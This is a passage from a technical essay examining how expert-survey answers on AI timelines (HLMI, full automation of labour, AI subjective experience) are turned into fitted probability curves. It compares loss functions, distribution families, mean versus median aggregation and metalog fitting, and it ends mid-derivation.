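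$$L_{\log} = -\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[p_i \ln F(t_i) + (1-p_i)\ln\left(1-F(t_i)\right)\right]$$

As before, $p_i$ is the probability paired with the $i$-th date and $F(t_i)$ is the height of the curve there. Log loss is smallest when the two are equal, but the minimum isn't zero, so the useful figure is the excess over that minimum. For single answers it compares with squared error like this:

| Stated | Fitted | Squared gap (squared points) | Excess log loss | Factor in odds |
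|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 100 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 100 | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 99% | 81 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 98 | 0.37 | 111 |
| 90% | 99.986% | 99.7 | 0.56 | 777 |

The 777-fold miss is no worse than fitting 60% to a respondent who said 50% when measured by squared error, but about 27 times worse when measured by log loss. Squared error can't grow much further, because a curve can exceed a stated 90% by at most 10 points, whereas log loss keeps growing as the curve approaches 100%.

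This ceiling probably explains why the bad fits never miss the 50% date. Missing a 90% answer adds at most 100 squared points to the error if the curve is too high there, and missing a 10% answer adds at most 100 if the curve is too low. Missing the median can add up to 2,500. When a gamma curve cannot match all three answers, the curve with the smallest total error often misses one of the outer ones completely.

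The respondent with answers of 5, 20 and 150 years shows the difference. These two gamma curves are close to the best available under each loss function:

| | Stated | Squared-error fit (shape 1.5, scale 16.9) | Log-loss fit (shape 0.7, scale 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 5 years | 10% | 10.2% | 16.1% |
| At 20 years | 50% | 50.0% | 39.2% |
| At 150 years | 90% | 99.95% | 92.4% |
| Sum of squared gaps | | 99 | 159 |
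| Excess log loss | | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Moving the respondent's 90% date from 50 years to 150 leaves the squared-error fit almost unchanged, because adjusting the curve would barely reduce the squared error. The log-loss fit does change, and it misses all three answers by a moderate amount.

The log-loss fit has a drawback that Adamczewski doesn't discuss. This respondent's 50% date was 20 years, but the log-loss curve doesn't reach 50% until about 31. The survey is best known for its 50% dates, so somebody could reasonably prefer the squared-error curve, which gets that date right but fits the distant one poorly. He calls log loss "the appropriate loss function for CDF data", but he justifies this by analogy with a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which he says is only an intuitive motivation. Which errors matter depends on what the curve is for, and squared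 error is a poor choice for studying the tails.

From the nine plots, he concludes that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, and that most squared-error fits are close to the log-loss fits. He presents this as an informal analysis. He got the 15% figure by looking at where the bad examples begin in his ranking, and there is no sharp line between a poor fit and an extremely poor one.

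### Curves that pass through every answer

Even with a better loss function, a curve with two parameters usually can't match three points exactly. Adamczewski thinks a fitted curve should at least pass through the respondent's answers, unless there is a strong theoretical reason to override them. For instance, if experts thought of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, that might justify imposing a normal distribution. He knows of no such argument for the gamma or any other family here.

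An obvious remedy is a family with three parameters, and he tried the generalised gamma, which adds one by raising the waiting time to a power. After extensive trials he concluded that it cannot match every set of three answers, but he couldn't find or write a proof. A short calculation supports him. On a logarithmic scale, changing the power stretches the curve and changing the scale shifts it, so neither affects the ratio of the gap between the 50% and 90% dates to the gap between the 10% and 50% dates. Only the remaining parameter changes this ratio, and with a positive power the ratio can range from about 0.37 up to 1. For the answers 5, 20 and 150 the ratio is 1.45, so the generalised gamma cannot match them.

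He therefore used what he calls flexible distributions, which he developed himself. They pass exactly through three points, or any other number, in a smooth and fairly simple curve, and the user can set a lower or upper bound. They are based on interpolation theory, but the mathematics is proprietary. Readers can try them on the website of his product, MakeDistribution, and his analysis code calls its paid service.

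He reduced the problem by storing every fitted curve in the public repository, so anybody can rerun the aggregation and check his results without paying. Applying the same method to new answers, such as those from the 2024 round, is harder, and no outsider can inspect the formula that draws the curve between the points. An independent check could use a published family of distributions such as the metalog, or join each person's answers with straight lines. Straight lines would be crude, but they would show whether the aggregate depends on his way of smoothing.

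### Why the combined curve barely moved

Adamczewski recombined the individual curves with each change in turn. Switching the gamma fits from squared error to log loss hardly changed the aggregate, and replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones changed it only slightly more. The Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, each fitted with both loss functions, also made little difference.

These tests are good evidence that bad fits were not responsible for the HLMI date in the published 2023 aggregate. They include curves with quite different tails, and one set of curves that matches every answer exactly. If bad fits had been responsible for the date, removing them should have changed it.

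His explanation is that most of the fits were acceptable. He also plotted the errors at each answer and found that in most cases about 80% of them were quite close to zero, although several of the distributions were clearly lopsided. He admits he still doesn't "fully understand" why such errors affect the aggregate so little. He did not investigate further, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the arithmetic of averaging.

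The first is that the 777-fold error is in odds, while the survey team averaged probabilities. In probability, the error is 10 percentage points for one respondent. If 15% of respondents had curves 10 points too high at the same date, the average would be 1.5 points too high. Around 2047 the combined HLMI curve rises by more than one point a year, so an error of that size would move the 50% date by about a year. The worst misses also aren't near 2047. In his most extreme example, the miss occurs 150 years after the survey.

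But the 10-point limit applies only at the dates the respondent named, and a curve can be further off between them. For the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 150 years, the squared-error gamma gives 93% at 60 years. A straight line between the answers for 20 and 150 years gives 62% on a linear time scale and 72% on a logarithmic one. If 15% of respondents had gaps like these at the same date and in the same direction, the average would move by 3 to 5 points, which would be visible on his charts. The aggregate moved less, so such errors must be rarer, spread over different dates, or offset by errors in the other direction.

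Some of these errors probably cancel. A gamma curve that can't match three answers tends to miss them in alternating directions. The log-loss curve for the respondent with answers of 5, 20 and 150 years was too high, then too low, then too high, while the original composite respondent's curve missed slightly in the opposite directions. Hundreds of people named different dates, so in any given year some curves are too high and others are too low. The errors can't cancel completely, given the lopsided misses that Adamczewski found.

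Disagreement between respondents is probably the strongest reason the aggregate barely changed. The curves of the two composite respondents in the previous section were 23 percentage points apart at 20 years, while the Weibull and the lognormal for a single respondent differed by only 2 points at 30 years. Real respondents were much further apart than the two composites. In the fixed-years half, the middle 70% of answers about HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. When curves differ this much, the shape of their average depends mostly on where they lie and little on the exact form of each.

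### Averaging odds would be less forgiving

The poor fits do little harm because the analysts combine the curves by taking their ordinary average. Another well-known rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives much more weight to extreme forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, two experts say 1% and 10%, and then the first changes 1% to 0.1%. The ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, even though the first expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

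Under that rule, a curve that gives 99.986% instead of 90% could greatly change the result. If 15% of respondents had a 777-fold error in their odds, in the same direction and at the same date, the group's odds would be wrong by a factor of about 2.7, enough to turn 50% into 73%. Replacing 90% with 99.986% for those respondents would change the ordinary average by 1.5 percentage points.

He couldn't use the rule on these data. In nearly every year, some of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that the computer treats them as exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such value can force the whole result to 0% or 100%. Many respondents also typed 0% or 100%. Extreme values can be pulled in to some limit first, but the choice of limit then largely determines the answer. When he tried different limits, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary average if every probability below about 10%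 was raised to 10% and every one above 90% was lowered to 90%. He considers those limits severe, since the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

### Mean or median

Adamczewski replaced the mean of the curves with their median, which changed the result far more than any change of distribution family. The median curve shows the middle respondent's probability at each year. In every case he plotted, it starts below the mean curve and later crosses above it. The median therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, so its forecast is more concentrated.

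His histograms for full automation of labour show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pull the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. For 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived, and the remaining doubters pull the mean below the median. The HLMI answers follow the same pattern, but with less skew and no clear split into two clusters.

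The same effect appears in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. Among the half of respondents who were asked about fixed years, the mean probability of full automation within 50 years was 24.7% and the median was 10%.

He prefers the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability at each year or the middle year at each probability. He suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. It is true for an odd number of steadily rising curves, because the middle probability in a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents have reached 50% by then, which is also exactly when the middle 50% year is no later than the given year. The same holds for any other probability. With an even number of respondents, the usual averaging of the two middle values can make the two curves differ, but with over a thousand respondents those values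 are normally so close that the difference doesn't matter.

This is convenient but is little evidence of which rule gives better forecasts, and he rates his own confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He has high confidence in the flexible distributions but rates their numerical effect as "minimal".

The median can also be misleading when answers are polarised. If one camp is near 0% and the other near 100%, the median curve climbs steeply when the second camp becomes the majority, as though the group were sure of the date. The mean rises slowly, which better reflects that the group as a whole is undecided, but it gives a probability that few individuals hold.

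### Tasks or occupations

The wording of the milestone has a larger effect again. Adamczewski's summary table compares his preferred result with the two published ones:

| Milestone | Curves | Combined by | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL together | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI (tasks) | Gamma, squared error | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
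| FAOL (occupations) | Gamma, squared error | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The second and third rows differ only in the milestone, and their 50% years are 63 years apart. Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% year for FAOL, which makes the gap 69 years. Adamczewski quotes their figure elsewhere in his report but doesn't explain why the table has 2110. That number may come from his new code, or it may be a copying error, since the row above has the same number. The 80% year for FAOL, 2843, is centuries later than any date the survey mentioned. In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the 50% year for FAOL was 2098, still 56 years after the one for HLMI.

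Comparing the first row with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the curves, because the milestone, the distribution family and the combining rule all differ. His separate tests show that the family contributes very little, so the move from 2047 to 2073 must come almost entirely from including the FAOL answers and using the median. The median also explains why the first row's 20% and 80% years are only 55 years apart, against 79 for HLMI alone, even though the row includes the much later FAOL answers.

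Adamczewski combines the two milestones because he regards them as two wordings of nearly the same question and thinks readers will remember only one number whatever the authors do. To see which one, he looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven quoted a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. This small sample suggests that the earlier date, the one for HLMI, is quoted more often. He gave the two questions equal weight when pooling the answers, drawing repeatedly from the FAOL answers because fewer people had received that question.

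A critic could object that nobody was asked the combined question, and that reporting 2073 hides a contradiction in the answers that readers should know about. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable. He replies that the original team already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so it can't consistently object to merging as such. He has only moderate confidence in this change.

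The choice greatly affects what readers learn. The published HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047. In his recommended summary, full automation of tasks or occupations is "unlikely (20%)" by 2048. Both results come from the same survey, and replacing every gamma curve with a perfect fit would barely narrow the gap between them.

### Individual forecasts and the spread of opinion

Adamczewski is most confident in his change to the charts. The earlier charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves and a 95% confidence band for the average, and he suspects that casual readers may have mistaken the band for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. His charts instead shade the middle half of respondents, whose probabilities range from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

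His tests of the aggregate don't show that a band like this is reliable, because the band's edges are percentiles of the individual curves, where errors don't average out as they do in the mean. He built the band from flexible curves, which pass through each expert's answers, but that doesn't make them more accurate at dates outside the range of those answers. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median year given for a 10% chance of FAOL was 2063, 40 years away. For at least half of that group, the probability for 2048 therefore comes from the part of the curve before their first answer. The claim that a quarter of experts give less than 1% by 2048 depends partly on the shape of the flexible curves there, and he doesn't report how much the band would change with another family of curves.

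Claims about particular respondents depend even more directly on their fitted curves. The respondent with answers of 5, 20 and 150 years said there was a 1 in 10 chance that HLMI would take more than 150 years. Under the squared-error gamma, that chance is about 1 in 2,000. An analyst who used the gamma curves to count the researchers who give such a long delay at least a 5% chance would leave this person out.

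## Full automation of labour: a median year beyond the years asked about

The 2023 survey's 50% year for full automation of labour (FAOL), 2116, lies 43 years beyond the last date in the fixed-years form, so for half the respondents that part of the forecast comes entirely from the fitted gamma curves. The other rounds have the same problem, as figures from Grace and colleagues show, with the 2024 date from Portfolio.hu:

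| Survey | FAOL answers | 10% year | 50% year | Last date in the fixed-years form | Years beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 | 2066 | 72 |
| 2022 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 | 2072 | 92 |
| 2023 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2073 | 43 |
| 2024 | | | 2098 | 2074, if the form stayed the same | 24 |

These dates change much more between surveys than the HLMI dates. From 2016 to 2022, the 50% year for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the one for FAOL moved 26 years later. The FAOL shift is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic, because it rests on so few answers and such a long extrapolation. There is better evidence for the 48-year fall in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared only the people who had entered their own 50% years and found a significant drop (p = 0.0052, Yuen's test). This supports a fall but can't confirm its size, because the test excludes everyone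 whose 50% year was extrapolated.

Nobody has explained why the forecasts for FAOL are so much later than those for HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so no respondent had to reconcile them. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates for FAOL. Some may also have thought the question was about adoption, although its wording ruled that out.

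Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for a disaster that permanently ends research. A gamma curve can represent that possibility only as a very late date.

Sarma and colleagues treat the 69-year gap as a framing effect. The gap is puzzling under the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, but they quote the less demanding definition from Müller and Bostrom's poll, which would make the gap easy to understand.

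### Answers and extrapolation in the published curve

Adamczewski tabulates the raw FAOL answers from 2023:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until 90% likely | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Probability within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Probability within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
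| Probability within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The fixed-years form works well for a nearer milestone. For retail salespeople, the median answer was 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073, so the three years asked about covered most of the typical respondent's curve, compared with only the bottom tenth for FAOL.

How much of the published curve rests on answers depends on the height. Adamczewski's rerun of the gamma method gives the 20% and 80% years:

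| Point on the aggregate curve | Fixed-years half | Fixed-probabilities half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in 2051 | Between the 20-year and 50-year answers | Before the first answer for more than half |
| 50% in 2116 | 43 years after the last answer | Between the first and last answers for many, after the last for somewhat under half |
| 80% in 2843 | 770 years after the last answer | After the last answer for at least 85% |

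The fixed-years answers also limit the curves that can fit them. The mean answers were 12.3% for 2043 and 24.7% for 2073, so any rising curves that match the answers must average between those two values in 2051. In 2116 the curves could average anything from 24.7% to 100%. For HLMI at its 50% year, the limits were only 20 percentage points apart.

Respondents in the fixed-probabilities half gave dates that reach well past 2073. In 2116, the probability for anyone whose 90% date has passed must be between 90% and 100%, so this half's contribution to the average for that year is fairly secure. An analyst who wanted a late date that doesn't depend on fitting could report this half's median 50% year, 2093, though this form of question usually biases answers towards early dates.

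### Four curves through the same two answers

Suppose a respondent gave the median fixed-years answers: 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. None of the usual families can give exactly 0% at 10 years, since they all allow some chance at every date after the present. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match the other two answers exactly. The gamma formula needs a computer to solve, but three other common families have simpler formulas:

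$$F_{\text{Weibull}}(t)=1-e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$$

$$F_{\text{log-logistic}}(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

$$F_{\text{lognormal}}(t)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution, and the other Greek letters and $k$ are the adjustable numbers. For the Weibull, setting $F(20)=0.02$ and $F(50)=0.10$ and taking logarithms twice gives

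$$k=\frac{\ln\left(\ln 0.90/\ln 0.98\right)}{\ln(50/20)}\approx 1.80$$

and then a scale $\lambda$ of about 174 years. The other families follow in the same way:

| Family | Fitted values | At 10 years | At 35 years | 50% point (years) | 90% point (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | $k=1.80$, $\lambda=174$ | 0.6% | 5.4% | 142 | 277 |
| Gamma | shape 1.98, scale 96 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 159 | 371 |
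| Log-logistic | $\beta=1.85$, $\alpha=164$ | 0.6% | 5.4% | 164 | 538 |
| Lognormal | $\sigma=1.19$, $\mu=5.43$ | 0.4% | 5.7% | 229 | 1,047 |

Between the answers, the families agree to within a third of a percentage point. Beyond them, the median ranges from 2165 to 2252 and the 90% year from 2300 to 3070, depending on the family. At 10 years, all the curves give probabilities so low that a respondent typing whole numbers might well enter 0, so the third answer doesn't help to choose between them.

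For three of the families, the size of the disagreement comes from a short calculation. Each has a function $g$ that turns its CDF into a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time: $\ln(-\ln(1-p))$ for the Weibull, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for the log-logistic and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ for the lognormal. The step from 20 years to 50 multiplies the time by 2.5, so the median is

$$t_{50\%}=50\times 2.5^{\,r},\qquad r=\frac{g(0.5)-g(0.1)}{g(0.1)-g(0.02)}$$

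The exponent $r$ is 1.14 for the Weibull, 1.30 for the log-logistic and 1.66 for the lognormal. In each case the analyst extends the line past the second answer by more than the distance between the two answers.

Ord describes a similar result from a field with far more data, the study of how often AI agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a log-logistic curve for this, and another analyst compared it with a Weibull curve. The log-logistic fitted only slightly better, but the two curves differed a lot in the tails. The task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time was one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. If the tail is that uncertain with many observations, two answers from one person can hardly determine it.

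### What each family assumes about the hazard rate

The hazard rate is the density divided by the probability that the event hasn't happened yet:

$$h(t)=\frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

For the four fitted curves, the hazard rate per year is:

| Years after the survey | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.18% | 0.38% | 0.66% | 1.16% | 2.4% |
| Gamma | 0.19% | 0.37% | 0.54% | 0.71% | 0.88% |
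| Log-logistic | 0.18% | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.55% | 0.33% |
| Lognormal | 0.21% | 0.33% | 0.35% | 0.31% | 0.21% |

The respondent's answers imply an average hazard of about 0.10% a year over the first 20 years and 0.28% over the next 30, so the respondent thinks the chance per year will nearly triple. The answers don't cover later years, and each family extrapolates with its own formula. The Weibull hazard keeps rising without limit. The gamma hazard levels off just above 1% a year. The lognormal and log-logistic hazards peak after about 85 and 150 years, respectively, and then fall.

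A simpler assumption is that the hazard stays at 0.28% a year after 2073. The median would then be 257 years away, later than under any of the four families, because all four have a higher hazard in the decades after 2073. Trying several standard families is a useful check, but it can understate uncertainty when the families share an assumption.

A respondent who answered 2% and 10% might take a long run of failures as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked, which would fit a lognormal or log-logistic shape. Or they might expect effort and computing power to keep growing, which would fit a Weibull shape.

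### One percentage point of rounding

The answer "2%" may be a rounded version of a vaguer opinion. Keeping the 50-year answer at 10% and changing only the 20-year answer moves the median like this:

| Answer at 20 years | Weibull | Gamma | Log-logistic | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 120 | 116 | 154 |
| 2% | 142 | 159 | 164 | 229 |
| 3% | 201 | 215 | 241 | 355 |

Changing the probability at 20 years by one percentage point moves the median by 38 to 126 years, which is comparable to the 87-year gap between the Weibull and lognormal medians in the middle row. If "2%" was rounded from a value between 1.5% and 2.5%, the Weibull median could be anywhere from 122 to 168 years and the lognormal median from about 187 to 282.

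The direction of the change is also odd. A respondent who lowers the 20-year answer has become more sceptical about the near future and no less sceptical about 2073, yet the fitted median becomes earlier. This happens because the lower answer makes the curve steeper between 20 and 50 years, and every distribution family carries that steepness forward. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities half had a similarly steep curve, with 10% at 40 years and 50% at 70. If the fixed-years respondent's dates had the same ratio, the 10% answer at 50 years would imply a median of about 88 years, or 2111. The two halves of the sample nearly agree about when FAOL becomes 10% likely, and much of the apparent gap between them at 50% may come from the small numbers entered for 2043.

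Answers of 0% cause a related difficulty. The survey team's method fits all three answers by squared error, so it treats the 0% at 10 years as exact, although the respondent may have meant only "under half a percent". Fitting the zero pulls the gamma curve down slightly at 20 years and lowers the median from 159 years to about 150.

Roughly 15% of the fixed-years half, or more, must have given 0% for all three dates, because the 15th percentile answer for 50 years was 0%. A gamma curve centred on 2100 with a very narrow spread fits those answers almost perfectly, and so does one centred a million years from now. Their squared errors are almost the same, so where the fitted curve is centred depends on the starting values of the computer search and on when it stops. Answers of 0%, 0% and 1% are nearly as bad, since a narrow curve centred not long after 2073 fits them extremely well, and the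 analyst then assigns a strong sceptic a median in this century or early in the next.

A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the survey, argues that nobody would type 100% to mean something like 90%, and so takes such answers as overconfidence. That seems right for 100%, but it is less convincing for 0%, because a sensible belief could be only a fraction of a percentage point higher, and that fraction has a large effect on the curve.

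### Theoretical reasons for a particular family

The answers don't determine which family to use, so a good theory of how technologies arrive would be valuable. In an online discussion, *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. log-normal)*, one contributor calls the lognormal a good first guess for AI timelines but thinks its tails are too thin at both ends. Alternatives proposed there include the distribution of the waiting time for a fixed number of random events, the distribution of the maximum of many random samples, and the log-logistic. Each has some rationale that can be compared with the FAOL question.

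If the gamma curve describes a series of breakthroughs, the fitted shape of 1.98 would mean about two of them, taking 96 years each on average. If the respondent had typed 1% instead of 2%, the shape would be about 3.05, meaning three breakthroughs averaging 44 years each. With 3% it would be about 1.4, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of breakthroughs. This interpretation explains little, because the number of breakthroughs depends on how the respondent rounds a small percentage, and nobody asked respondents how many they thought were still needed.

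The Weibull distribution is a common limit for the shortest of many independent waiting times. It would suit a milestone that arrives when the first of many research programmes succeeds, as HLMI might. FAOL, by definition, arrives when the last occupation becomes automatable, so it depends on the longest wait.

In the standard theory, the longest of many waits follows an extreme-value distribution. If the waiting times for individual occupations have heavy tails, this is a Fréchet distribution, which has a median of 398 years and a 90% point more than 10,000 years away when fitted through the 2% and 10% points. If the tails are thinner, it is a Gumbel distribution, which has a median of 118 years when fitted through the same points. This argument fits the definition of FAOL most closely, and it allows a wider range of medians than the four families in the table. It also assumes that occupations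 are automated independently, whereas one general system might automate hundreds of them at about the same time.

A lognormal distribution follows when the waiting time is the product of many independent factors, such as the amount of work needed divided by the number of researchers and by their productivity. This is reasonable if the pace is steady. But if the inputs to research grow exponentially, each order of magnitude of computing power takes the same number of years to add. Someone whose uncertainty about the required computing power spans several orders of magnitude, and is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, should then have a normal distribution over dates, which has a much thinner late tail than a lognormal.

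Another participant in the discussion thinks the probability of advanced AI is growing exponentially. A hazard rate can keep growing exponentially, unlike a cumulative probability, which can't exceed 100%. A hazard rate that grows by 4% a year matches both of the respondent's answers and gives a median of 94 years.

The log-logistic distribution can come from uncertainty about how difficult a task is. If a rising Weibull hazard is multiplied by an unknown factor with an exponential distribution, the overall distribution is log-logistic. Years without success are then evidence that the factor is low, so the hazard eventually falls. Tom Davidson's forecasting framework, explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, extends this kind of reasoning. It treats the search for artificial general intelligence as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success, and its central estimate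 is an 8% chance of success by 2036, given none so far.

In the simplest version of such a model, with one trial a year, the hazard can only fall. If the model gives 2% within 20 years, it gives 4.9% within 50, about half of what the FAOL respondent said. Davidson uses three definitions of a trial, and the hazard could rise under a definition that counts more trials per year as effort grows. The model would then need a forecast of effort for the next century, so the extrapolation would depend on that input instead of on the choice of distribution family.

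None of these arguments is strong enough to justify using one family of distributions for everybody. They are more useful when respondents can say which one resembles their own reasoning. The contributor who proposed the alternatives also guesses that the best forecast anyone could build would beat a simple family by only one or two bits, which means giving the true outcome two to four times as much probability. That may be true for scoring, but it gives little assurance that a quoted median is accurate.

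### Why the average moves less than the individual curves

This seems to conflict with Adamczewski's finding that the aggregate hardly changes when the distribution family does. He reports no separate figures for FAOL under each family. The closest he comes is a footnote saying that his own curves, which use flexible distributions and the median of respondents, give 50% years very similar to the published 2047 and 2116. He changed both the family and the combining rule, so the two effects might have offset each other. The rest of the explanation is inference from the answers and the arithmetic.

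The survey team averages respondents' probabilities for each year, and the choice of family changes these much less than it changes the dates. For the respondent who answered 2% and 10%, the Weibull, gamma, log-logistic and lognormal curves are all between 22% and 28% in 2116, even though their medians are up to 87 years apart. If every fixed-years respondent had a gap that large in the same direction, the aggregate would move by less than 3 points, and most respondents' gaps are probably smaller. In Adamczewski's histograms for 2080 and 2100, the answers gather near 0% and near 100%. A respondent who is almost certain that FAOL will have arrived by 2100 has a curve near 100% whichever family is fitted, so the average depends mainly on how many people are in each group.

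A difference of a few percentage points still matters more for FAOL than for HLMI, because the FAOL curve is flatter. It climbs from 20% to 50% at about half a percentage point a year, so a shift of 2.5 points would move the 50% date by five years, or somewhat more if the curve is levelling off there. The choice of distribution family could therefore move the median of 2116 by perhaps a decade, but is unlikely to move it by 87 years.

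This argument is weaker for the people near 0%. Their curves add almost nothing to the average in 2073, but they have to rise eventually, and the 80% year depends on when they do. By 2843, at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities half have passed their own 90% dates, so that half's average is probably above 90%. The fixed-years half must then average less than 70% for the overall average to be 80%. "Never" answers can't explain much of the shortfall, because that option affected only the fixed-probabilities half, where the mean answers imply only two to four entries of the 100,000,000-year placeholder for each question.

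The shortfall must come mostly from fixed-years respondents who gave low probabilities that rose slowly. Answers of 1%, 2% and 5% imply a nearly constant hazard of 0.1% a year, and the matching gamma curve still leaves a 43% chance that FAOL hasn't arrived by 2843. A lognormal curve through the last two of those answers leaves 65%. Between 2110 and 2843, the aggregate rises by an average of only one percentage point every 24 years, and more slowly towards the end. If using a different family of curves lowered the aggregate by 3 points near the end of that period, the 80% year would move at least seven decades later without any change in the respondents' answers.

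## The 2024 survey on AI subjective experience: trying flexible families in turn

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and eight colleagues took each respondent's three answers, tried up to four flexible distributions in a fixed order, and kept the first one that reproduced the answers, rather than using one family for everybody. The event being forecast is the existence of an AI system with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. This event is unusual for a timeline survey because some people think it may already have happened.

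### The samples and the forecasts

The survey ran in May 2024. The team emailed a random selection of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022, and 582 took part, or 6.2% of those the emails reached. The invitation gave the topic only as AI, so interest in machine consciousness probably didn't determine who replied. The team also surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

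About half of each sample got the fixed-years form, with 2024, 2034 and 2100 as the dates. The others typed the calendar years in which they thought the event 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The median answers were:

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability in 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability in 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
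| Year when 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |

The two groups' answers are close, but people within each group disagreed widely. The middle half of the researchers' answers for 2100 ran from 30% to 95%. Respondents separately estimated the chance that such a system will never exist, but the fitting did not use these estimates.

### Dropping the gamma

The team had named the Weibull, gamma and lognormal families in its preregistered analysis plan, but abandoned all three because none was flexible enough to represent many people's answers. Adamczewski makes the same complaint about the gamma.

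The gamma has another problem, which the team doesn't mention. A gamma curve that starts at the survey date assigns zero probability to the event having already happened, but the median member of the public put that probability at 5%.

The original plan did not cover trying families in sequence, how close a fit had to be, or leaving out respondents when no family fit closely enough. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* discloses all of these departures. They are sensible changes, but the team made them after seeing where the plan failed.

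Before fitting anything, the team removed answers of the year 9999 or later, sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, and people with fewer than three valid answers. That left 1,223 responses, which went through the families in this order:

| Family | Tried on | Required match at each answer | Responses fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalog | Everybody | Within 1 year | 812 |
| Johnson quantile-parameterized | Fixed-probabilities answers only | Within 1 year | 18 |
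| Mixture of three skew-normals | Everybody left | Within 1 percentage point | 90 |
| Shifted lognormal | Everybody left | Within 1 year | 194 |
| None of them | | | 109 |

A response moved down the table whenever the curve missed any of its three answers by more than the allowed amount. An allowance in years isn't equivalent to one in percentage points. For the composite respondent from the AI Impacts survey (10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50), one year corresponds to more than two and a half percentage points around the first answer and about half a point around the last.

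### Three answers, three equations

Two thirds of the fitted distributions were metalogs. Keelin (2016) designed the metalog to be flexible and quick to fit, and SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) describes it as a family for data whose generating mechanism is unknown. That description applies to the survey responses, since how each respondent formed an opinion about machine consciousness is unknown.

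Most families start from the CDF, but the metalog starts from the quantile function, which gives a date for each probability $y$. The version with three terms, applied to the logarithm of the waiting time $t$ so that no date can fall before the start, is

$$\ln t = a_1 + a_2\ln\frac{y}{1-y} + a_3\,(y-0.5)\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$$

The first coefficient sets the median, the second the spread, and the third the skew. Once an analyst has chosen a probability, everything on the right except the three coefficients is a known number, and each coefficient is only multiplied by such a number. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. The composite respondent's answers give

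$$a_1 - 2.197\,a_2 + 0.879\,a_3 = \ln 5$$

$$a_1 = \ln 20$$

$$a_1 + 2.197\,a_2 + 0.879\,a_3 = \ln 50$$

The middle equation is short because $\ln(0.5/0.5)$ is zero. Subtracting the first equation from the last leaves only $a_2$, and adding them then gives $a_3$. The coefficients are about 3.00, 0.52 and −0.27. No computer has to search for the best values, and the curve passes through all three answers exactly.

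Although the curve matches the respondent's answers exactly at 10%, 50% and 90%, its probabilities for dates past the last answer depend on the choice of formula. The curve reaches 99% after about 122 years and 99.9% after 297. The gamma with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9, which misses this person's answers by less than two percentage points, reaches those levels after 96 and 137 years.

### When the equations give an impossible curve

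The three equations for the coefficients always have a solution, but it isn't always a probability distribution. If somebody answers 10, 11 and 100 years, the coefficients are about 2.40, 0.52 and 1.20. The formula then puts the 1% date at 14.8 years, the 10% date at 10 years and the 26% date at 8.6 years. These dates get earlier as the probability rises, which would require a negative density.

To rule this out, the quantile function has to rise everywhere. Setting its slope above zero and simplifying gives a condition on the coefficients:

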